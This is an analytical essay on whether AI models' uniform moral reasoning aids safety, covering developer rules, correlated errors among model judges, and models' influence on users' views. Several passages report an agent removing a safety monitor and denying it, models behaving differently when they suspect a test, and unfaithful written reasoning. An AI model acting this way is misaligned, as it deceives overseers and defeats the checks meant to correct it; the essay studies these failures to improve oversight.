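A narrow default costs variety, but it also tells developers more about what their model will say. That may be a good trade on moral questions, where even a rare bad answer can do harm. The safety argument for uniformity runs as follows:

1. If a model's behaviour is predictable, its developers can test it before release.
2. A model that reasons about moral questions in a uniform way is predictable.
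3. What a model says about morality indicates what it will do.
4. So uniform moral reasoning makes a model safer.

OpenAI accepts part of this. Its Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave, and the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that default rules make behaviour predictable for very large numbers of users. Detailed guidance also reduces variation in responses to similar prompts.

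Variation in a model's answers makes testing harder. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 1% of its answers to some question. A developer who samples 100 answers has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous ones, and needs about 300 samples to bring that chance below 5%. If users then ask the question a million times, about 10,000 of the answers will contain dangerous advice. One sample would be enough if the model always gave the same answer.

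This is a good argument for wanting very similar answers to the same question when a bad answer is dangerous. It covers questions the developer didn't test only if the developer assumes that the model will treat them like the tested ones.

### Equal treatment and neutrality

Another argument for uniform answers is that people who ask the same question should get the same treatment. Suppose two employees ask whether to report a colleague who has padded an expense claim, and the model tells one to report it and the other to keep quiet. If the answers differed only because of random sampling, at least one of the employees has grounds for complaint.

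In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards to similar situations. In the Spec's example, two students, Mike and Maria, hand in the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem. If Mike gets 5 out of 5, Maria must get 5 as well.

Lotteries make sense when there isn't enough of something to go round, but a model can give both employees good advice, so giving them the same chance of each answer doesn't justify a random draw. The main weakness of the argument for uniform answers is that it doesn't settle what the answer should be. A model that told everyone to keep quiet would treat them all equally, and so would one that gave everyone the case for each side.

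The other argument for the template, and the best one, is that even a slightly persuasive answer from a popular model could change many minds, because chat models have more than a billion users between them. If a one-sided answer persuades one reader in a hundred, a columnist with 10,000 readers changes 100 minds, while a model that gives the answer to a billion people changes ten million, all in the same direction. If the model picked its side at random, the totals would balance, but each reader would still get a one-sided answer. A balanced survey avoids both problems.

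OpenAI wants models to follow instructions rather than their own view of what is good for society, because otherwise the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a testable definition of neutrality called "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should agree that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on both sides. By this definition, an answer with 60% approval on each side is more neutral than one with 80% on one side and 40% on the other, or one with 50% on each.

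Stray rejects some simpler definitions. A model trained to have no effect on people's beliefs would have to lie to stop them changing their minds, and a model that says only true things can still mislead by its choice of facts.

Neutrality counts against a shared stance, which is a problem for defenders of uniformity. On everyday conflicts that divided people almost evenly, Russo and colleagues found that models mostly leaned towards the same verdict. If all models lean the same way, they push a billion users in the same direction. Even an answer that surveys the competing views takes a position on ethics if it always ends with "it depends on your values", and someone who believes that lying is always wrong won't find it neutral. Such an answer probably pushes users less than an essay for one side would, but Stray's test would at least show how each side sees it.

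### What the developers' rules ask for

Some of the template follows from rules that developers have published. The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganises the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one just to please them.

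According to the March essay on the Spec, a model may adjust its tone to hints in the conversation, but it should give up objectivity only on explicit instruction, so that everyone involved can see the change. OpenAI also promises not to deliberately undermine objectivity through its own system messages in ChatGPT.

An older wording of the rule comes even closer to describing the template, because it calls for a list of positions without a favourite. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes it as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance".

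The sample answers in the October 2025 Spec contain other familiar moves. When a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, the assistant in the approved answer first declines to give direct financial advice, later offers to set out the case for and against the stock, and ends by asking how the user would like to proceed. This example illustrates a rule about advice best left to licensed professionals, so it doesn't show that OpenAI wants the same treatment for free will. But a model trained on many answers like it could learn this structure and use it on other topics.

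OpenAI, at least, therefore intends its models to survey the positions without picking a favourite. It also intends them to hedge when they really are uncertain, since under the Spec they should be honest about uncertainty. It doesn't intend a fixed layout. The October 2026 revision dropped most of the detailed rules on style, and models should adapt their style to what people prefer. OpenAI doesn't want moral commentary everywhere either. For example, a model breaks the rules if it demands an ethical justification before helping a user with a business plan for a tobacco company.

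Anthropic's rules for Claude put more weight on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants, and it has a central role in training. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says it cares less about Claude's ethical theorising than about its ability to act well in a specific context. People from many ethical traditions should be able to recognise Claude's conduct as "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy".

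This calls for answers that change with the circumstances, which is the opposite of template collapse. But a model that aims to seem sensible to every tradition may also learn to avoid anything one of them would reject. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, says in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that ethical disagreement is real but that people across cultures have "a kind of shared ethics", such as a dislike of being manipulated. If she is right, part of the agreement between models is justified.

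The way Anthropic uses its constitution might also make answers more alike. Anthropic says that Claude itself uses the constitution to produce several kinds of synthetic training data. Examples that one model writes from one text may share habits that don't come from the text.

### How well models follow these rules

OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. Training can lag behind the Spec, accidentally teach the wrong thing, or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then fail in a new situation.

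*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios for tracking the gap. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved broadly from older models to newer ones, and that a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. When it released an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI also reported significantly better compliance than its best system had shown the previous May.

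These results are encouraging about the Spec as a whole, but they provide little evidence about moral questions. The scenarios cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each, so they test each rule only lightly. The rules are also open to interpretation. In a project that used a model to rank answers by how well they followed the Spec, OpenAI noted that a rule about serving every point on the opinion spectrum could be read in many ways. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. If that training made it favor balanced surveys, it would tend to rate them as following the Spec.

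Outside evidence is less favourable. The answers that Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested fell far short of covering Americans' viewpoints, although OpenAI might not consider every viewpoint significant.

### Consistency and uniformity

The safety argument conflates consistency, which means treating similar cases the same way, with uniformity, which here means giving the same answer to dissimilar cases.

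Suppose Anna has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and someone offers her a concert ticket for that day. Ben has made the same promise and gets a football ticket. The name and the type of event don't matter, so these are like cases. Now suppose that Anna's child is taken to hospital that morning. Almost everyone would agree that this matters. Four imaginary models advise them:

| Model | Anna, concert | Ben, football | Anna, child in hospital |
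|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Keep the promise | Keep the promise | Break it |
| Uniform and firm | Keep the promise | Keep the promise | Keep the promise |
| Uniform and vague | It depends | It depends | It depends |
| Erratic | Keep the promise | Break it | Break it |

The erratic model fails a test that compares only Anna's concert with Ben's football match, but the other three pass. The test also needs the hospital case to distinguish the consistent model from the uniform ones.

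The October 2025 Spec contains a similar pair of examples, in which a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. If the user shows no distress, OpenAI approves an answer that takes an interest without agreeing and asks whether the newscasters ever fail to mention what the user was thinking. If the user adds that the belief is causing stress, OpenAI marks down the same text because it ignores the distress. OpenAI's examples thus treat it as an error to give the same proof different marks, and also to give the same reply to users in different states.

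Safety testing depends on consistency. If a model is consistent, a developer who has tested it on Anna's concert can predict its advice to Ben. A model that gives everyone the same firm answer is even easier to predict, but it tells a mother to go and carry boxes while her child is in hospital. Such a predictable fault is easy to find and fix if the testers think of the hospital case, but they would miss it if they measured only the layout or vocabulary of the answers.

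Much of the evidence for "predictable" moral reasoning shows uniformity across questions. Models open and close their answers in much the same way whatever the question, and Kasat and colleagues found the same elevated moral language across six different dilemmas. There is less evidence that models answer the same question consistently, and some models in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' survey of worldviews gave noticeably different answers from one run to the next.

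Ding and colleagues collected models' verdicts on 27 trolley dilemmas. Switching step-by-step reasoning on or off changed 3 verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 for Qwen 3. Some of these changes may be chance. Still, someone who used Qwen 3's verdicts in one mode to predict its verdicts in the other would have been wrong on about a quarter of the dilemmas.

Consistency is hard to measure because people disagree about which differences between cases matter. In the original trolley dilemma, all 15 model versions would sacrifice one stranger to save five people. When the one person was the chooser's own mother, only six would. A strict utilitarian would call this change inconsistent, but someone who believes in special duties to family would not. Testers can avoid assuming either theory by varying only details that hardly anyone considers relevant, like names, or that nearly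 everyone does, like a child in hospital.

### From moral talk to conduct

The second and third premises also work against each other. If a model says the same thing in every case, its words can't indicate which cases it will handle well. In the notation used for template collapse, let Z be what the model says and A what it does. Then

I(Z;A) ≤ H(Z)

so if Z never varies, H(Z) is zero and the words carry no information about the action. Imagine an agent that makes the same statement about the value of honesty before every task, then reports its mistakes in half of them and hides them in the other half. The statement is perfectly predictable and of no use for predicting the concealment.

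A model that always gives the same moral reasoning may also behave consistently. For example, a model that always says it won't deceive people may never deceive them. That would be valuable, but we could establish it only by observing the model's behaviour, since choices can vary while the language stays the same, as they did in Kasat and colleagues' dilemmas.

A longer explanation doesn't settle the question either. Kasat and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, often write out reasoning that misrepresents what led to their answers.

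Answers to famous dilemmas are an especially weak basis for prediction. All 15 model versions agreed on each of the first five trolley problems, which stay close to the textbook case, but they all agreed on only 6 of the other 22. Developers' own examples can have the same weakness. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what the model should do in hard cases.

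Agents at work also have to recognize moral questions without being told that they are facing one. For example, an agent told to make a program run faster may find that it can do so by disabling a safety check. Moral reasoning can help only once the agent notices the problem, and an essay question about safety doesn't test whether it would.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). We can't tell from a single incident how common such behaviour is, but it is the kind of failure we could easily miss if we judged models by their well-phrased answers about honesty.

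Neither company's rules rely on good moral reasoning alone. Anthropic's constitution instructs Claude to prioritise broad safety, mainly because Anthropic worries that its attempt to instil good values will fail. The new Model Spec similarly requires OpenAI's models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown. Both rules are precautions in case what a model says about morality turns out to be a poor guide to how it behaves.

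### Models that suspect a test

Even tests of conduct assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

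Suppose a developer runs 1,000 scenarios. The model recognises 950 of them as tests and behaves well in all of those, but it misbehaves in one of the 50 it takes to be real. The developer measures a failure rate of 0.1%, but the rate in real use, where the model does not detect a test, is 2%, or twenty times as high. Uniform good behaviour in the test would make the developer more confident even though the model was no safer.

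A model that flags a scenario as possibly artificial may still act as it would have otherwise. Developers can partly check whether suspicion changes its behavior by comparing how it acts in scenarios it flags and in those it doesn't, though the two sets may also differ in other ways.

OpenAI has tried to remove the difference with a rule. The new Spec requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task shows signs of being an evaluation, unless someone explicitly tells it not to. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects should count too. A more serious problem is that OpenAI has to test whether models obey the rule, and a model may recognise that test as well.

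Textbook dilemmas such as the trolley problem are probably the easiest tests for a model to recognise, because real users rarely face them. A moral problem hidden in an ordinary task, such as an error that an agent could quietly leave out of its report, is harder to spot. It also lets the tester observe what the model does, rather than what it says about honesty.

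## What is at risk when many models and users share one outlook

A predictable moral outlook can still be mistaken, and if most models share it, they will make the same mistakes and miss them when checking one another's work. Users may also adopt the models' opinions. And developers train new models on text that older models helped to write, which could preserve today's opinions. Evidence for one of these arguments may have no bearing on the others.

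### Judges that make the same mistakes

An extra judge helps only if it goes wrong on different cases. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Three identical judges always vote the same way, so their majority is still right only 80% of the time.

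A unanimous verdict is also weaker evidence when the judges are alike. If three independent judges are each right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.8%, so a unanimous verdict is right about 98% of the time. Identical judges always agree, but they are wrong 20% of the time. Developers rely on such agreement when they use one language model to grade another's answers, supply its rewards in training or watch for misbehaviour.

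Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, though, so even models that erred independently would agree more than 33% of the time.

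*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors reduce a panel's accuracy. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 items, if the models had been just as accurate individually but made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

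Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

With k = 9 judges and a correlation of φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly reduced it, because the correlation rose to 0.456.

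When every model gets a question wrong, no vote or selection among their answers can correct it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). The correlation between pairs of models had predicted a rate of only about 2%. Pairwise correlation isn't enough to determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, if three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, with no correlation between any two of them, all three could be wrong together in anywhere from 0% to 4% of cases. However, 17 problems is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

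Models also share errors on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

### Different companies or better models

An obvious remedy is to use a checker from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, which judged the same claims. The chance that two judges both accept a false claim is

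p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When the researchers read verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairs from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family, 0.26 compared with 0.36. But they still accepted the same falsehood 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8%. With another way of reading the activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

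To see why the gain is so small, suppose both judges accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. They then both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates instead lowers it to 4.2%.

This suggests that oversight may gain more from better models than from varied ones, which is a strong objection to the argument from correlated error. But if more accurate models also err more alike, as Kim and colleagues found, a growing share of the errors that remain as models improve will be ones that no other model catches.

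### From farming to hiring

The idea behind these studies is older than chat models. If every farmer plants the same crop, a single disease can destroy the whole harvest, and computer security researchers have long applied this comparison to software. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock like a crop disease, and even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

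In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, going in random order and using either a shared algorithm or their own evaluators. As a simple case, suppose one candidate is outstanding and the others are ordinary. The algorithm identifies the outstanding candidate 80% of the time, and each firm's own evaluator does so 60% of the time, independently of the other's. A ranking that misses the outstanding candidate puts that candidate last.

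| | Both firms use the algorithm | Both use their own evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone hires the outstanding candidate | 80% | 84% |
| Each firm's chance of being the one | 40% | 42% |

Each firm has a 42% chance if both use their own evaluators and a 40% chance if both use the algorithm. But each firm does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Its chance rises from 42% to 56% if the rival uses its own evaluator, and from 36% to 40% if the rival uses the algorithm.

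In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that, in a more general version of the model, firms that each pursue their own interest still hire candidates worth at least half of the best achievable total. They find this reassuring, but losing up to half would be serious. The proof also assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. A prejudice built into a shared algorithm could break that assumption, and if violations can be arbitrarily severe, the loss has no limit.

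Particular people can also be harmed if every firm rejects them for the same reason. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) examined whether monoculture leads to such uniform outcomes. In another study, Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, while random rankings would be expected to leave out only 0.3%. Some of them were probably weak candidates, since accurate rankings would also place such candidates low at every firm.

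Companies that choose a model to advise them on moral questions face similar incentives. Each may do best with the most reliable model, but if they all choose the same one, they lose the chance that one company's model would flag something another's missed.

### Can a shared moral verdict be a mistake?

Someone who thinks moral questions have no correct answers will say that models can't share an error about them. On this view, two models that both condemn a lie are like two people with the same taste in music.

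But much moral advice depends on facts and logic. If a panel of models approves an agent's treatment of a customer because they all overlooked the same clause in a contract, their verdict is faulty on any theory of ethics. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no answer key. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and present the two separately. If two judges each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. A tester could do the same with "the agent acted wrongly" and "the agent did not act wrongly". The test misses judges who consistently take the wrong side, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

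We can also measure errors against people's judgements instead of the truth, as Kohli did. Where the annotators were divided, a "wrong" answer may simply be a minority reading. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent votes. The models therefore depart from people's judgements in the same places, which would matter to someone who rejects moral truth but still wants a panel to reflect the range of human opinion.

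Models often lean the same way on moral conflicts that divide people evenly. Neither side of such a conflict is necessarily wrong, but a company that consulted several models would see a consensus and might never hear the objection that half the public would raise. It is still unknown how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel on moral questions, because these studies of panels used questions with agreed answers, in subjects such as language, law and mathematics.

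### Writing that sounds alike

The second argument is that public opinion could narrow if using a model changes what people think and the models all lean the same way. A change in how people write would not be enough to narrow opinion, since two people can defend opposite opinions in the same style.

Style does converge. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the writer's notes, their full paragraph or their rating of the proposal. The writers could edit this version until it expressed their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which.

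The readers' ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs varied less on 22 of 29 attributes. For example, the standard deviation of the writers' apparent confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 on a 100-point scale. Assistance made writers who had seemed unconfident appear about 18 points more confident, but added less than 3 points for those who had already seemed confident.

However, the writers' political opinions came across as 4.5 points more extreme. The paragraphs became more alike in manner without becoming more moderate, so AI assistance doesn't seem to turn every opinion into a balanced survey, at least when writers tell the model what they think. These ratings describe how the writers came across, so they don't show that anyone's opinion changed.

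Other experiments measured opinions directly. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested biased completions. In a survey afterwards, the participants' stated attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

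Writers may not notice this kind of influence. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people as they watched replays of their own AI-assisted writing sessions. The writers felt firmly in control even as they accepted suggestions that introduced new topics and framings.

### Moral views after talking to a model

Conversation can change moral judgements considerably. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4o to argue from either deontology or utilitarianism. Deontology holds that morality consists in following rules, such as a rule against intentionally sacrificing a bystander, while utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being.

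In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two models and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again. Harming someone produced the better overall outcome in half the dilemmas but not in the other half. Comparing the two halves gave each person separate scores for deontological and utilitarian inclinations.

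The table shows how far apart the two groups were, in standard deviations. It also gives the share of one group that an average member of the other would outscore, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Inclination | Straight after the discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.90 (82%) | 0.53 (70%) |
| Utilitarian | 0.98 (84%) | 0.73 (77%) |

These effects are large, and more than half of each difference remained after two weeks. But people judged the same dilemmas each time, so they may partly have remembered their conclusions about those cases, which would be a smaller change than adopting a new moral outlook.

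In a second experiment, 274 Americans talked to one of the models or to none, then rated 11 policy proposals, including compulsory organ donation and legal euthanasia. Compared with the control group, the deontological model raised deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations, and the utilitarian model raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67. Participants with stronger deontological inclinations tended to show less support for 10 of the 11 policies. The researchers found no such effect of the utilitarian model on policy opinions.

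A single counterargument can reverse someone's judgement. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), after a language model argued against their verdicts, 32% of participants changed their minds about diverting a trolley and 37% about pushing someone off a footbridge to stop one. No participants received counterarguments from a person, so the experiment can't show whether a model is more persuasive than a person.

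The best objection is that Lyu and colleagues told their models to take a side, while chat models by default usually survey several positions, which might broaden the views of someone who knew only one. The two models in the study also pushed people in opposite directions, and such influence makes people more alike only if the models lean the same way. There is evidence that chat models do lean the same way on many questions, but no experiment has tested whether months of ordinary use make users' moral views converge.

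Users can also ask a chat model for other views, and it will argue for either side of most public controversies, which few newspapers or teachers would do. This advantage helps only those who use it. Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Those writers edited the AI's text no more often than unwarned writers did, and preferred it just as often. So knowing about a distortion may not be enough to make people correct it.

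### Opinions that feed the next model

Any influence models have on opinion would last longer if it also reached later models. Models learn from text that earlier models wrote or shaped, so an opinion that is common today could stay common because models keep repeating it. This lock-in argument assumes that each model overstates the majority view and that enough of its output ends up in later training data.

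Suppose 30% of texts on some question express a minority view, and each new model doubles the odds of the majority view. The table shows the minority view's share of the text that the next model trains on.

| Round | All new text comes from models | Half comes from people who don't change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 24% |
| 2 | 10% | 22% |
| 3 | 5% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 21% |

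A steady supply of human text stops the decline, but only while people keep their own opinions. If the argument about influence is also right and models change people's opinions, the minority's share of the human half shrinks too, which makes lock-in much more likely.

Hodel and West (2025) studied a related process, the degradation that comes from training on model output. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* tested whether several different models would resist it. They started with identical copies of a small language model and divided the same Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. Each model trained on its own portion and wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. They then pooled and shuffled the models' output, divided it equally among the models for the next round of training, and repeated this for ten rounds.

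Performance was measured by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts real text. A single model did best at first, because it had the most data, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 models started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, the group of four did best, and the best number of models rose with the number of rounds. When the models were almost three times as large, the group of 16 did best over the ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the artificial text with real text improved performance, especially for the single model, but hardly changed the best number of models.

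This is fairly good evidence that differences between models can slow the loss of knowledge. It is weaker evidence about moral opinion, because predicting Wikipedia text is different from preserving minority views. The models differed because they had trained on different articles, so adding more companies might do less if their models gave answers as similar as today's models do.

An experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* suggests that a biased algorithm can sway people's judgments. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the algorithm's answer. They changed their own answer on 33% of trials when the algorithm's answer differed from theirs and on 0.3% when it matched. The rate may not carry over to moral questions, because people may hold moral convictions more firmly than opinions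 about faces.

One objection to the lock-in argument is that developers can deliberately change a model's outlook, and a small amount of training can move its default on questions of value. Lock-in would then depend more on developers' choices than on the training text. The process in the table preserves whatever is common, regardless of merit. Some common opinions deserve to last, such as the condemnation of slavery, but in many societies that was once a minority view.

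### Minorities missing from simulated surveys

Some researchers and companies already use language models in place of survey respondents, which is another way minority opinions can be lost. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) compared simulated Americans with respondents to a real survey from 2020. The study used GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, so its results describe an older generation of models. The models answered questions about abortion and unauthorised immigration in the role of 395 kinds of people, each a combination of sex, race, education and religion.

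On abortion, more than 95% of respondents chose the same option in 40% of the real groups. GPT-4 and the largest Llama showed that level of agreement in 80% of the groups, while the two smaller Llamas did not exceed the real figure. On immigration, the figures were about 30% for the real groups and nearly 100% for GPT-4 and the two larger Llamas.

The real difference is probably larger. The survey had about 6,500 respondents, an average of 16 per group, and groups with only one member are unanimous by definition, which raises the human figure.

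The simulated majority also depended on how much the prompt said about each person. When the prompt gave only a person's sex, GPT-4 mostly answered that abortion should always be a matter of personal choice. When it also gave race, education and religion, GPT-4's most common answer across the groups was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In a real survey, the answers of smaller groups add up to those of the larger groups they belong to.

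Li and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for matching the most likely opinion. If 60% of a group holds a view, a model that always gives that view will match a random member 60% of the time. A model that gives both views in proportion will match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). This explains why a system rewarded for matches would drop minority views, but it doesn't describe pretraining well. Pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a view that then appears in the text, so the model does best when its probabilities match the true proportions. Training on people's preferences is a more likely cause of the lost minority views.

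Whatever the cause, a campaign or government that relied on such respondents would underestimate dissent. If developers used them to decide which answers people want, the same error could enter the next model's training.

### What the alternatives would bring

People, schools and search engines also make opinion more uniform. A national curriculum gives a whole generation the same reading, and a search engine shows much the same pages to everyone who types the same words. It is fairer to compare chat models with these influences than with a society of independent thinkers. Kohli gives a rough comparison for errors of judgement, in which ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, and the nine models to 2.2 to 2.5. People share errors too, but they seem to share fewer. Schools in different countries and newspapers of different parties also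 contradict one another, whereas the same few models answer questions across countries and parties.

A wider range of moral outlooks would also include worse ones, so variety is worth having only if it doesn't reduce accuracy too much. If three independent judges are each right 65% of the time, their majority is right 72% of the time. Three identical judges who are right 80% of the time would do better. The independent judges would outperform them only if each were right more than about 71% of the time.

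The harm a bad outlook does also depends on the model's role. If a model on a panel excuses fraud, the other judges can outvote it, and its arguments may help them notice a weakness in their own. No one can outvote an agent that works alone, so if one model in a hundred is willing to deceive customers, the other 99 do not protect the people it deals with. The case for variety is therefore much stronger for models that advise or criticise than for models that act on their own.
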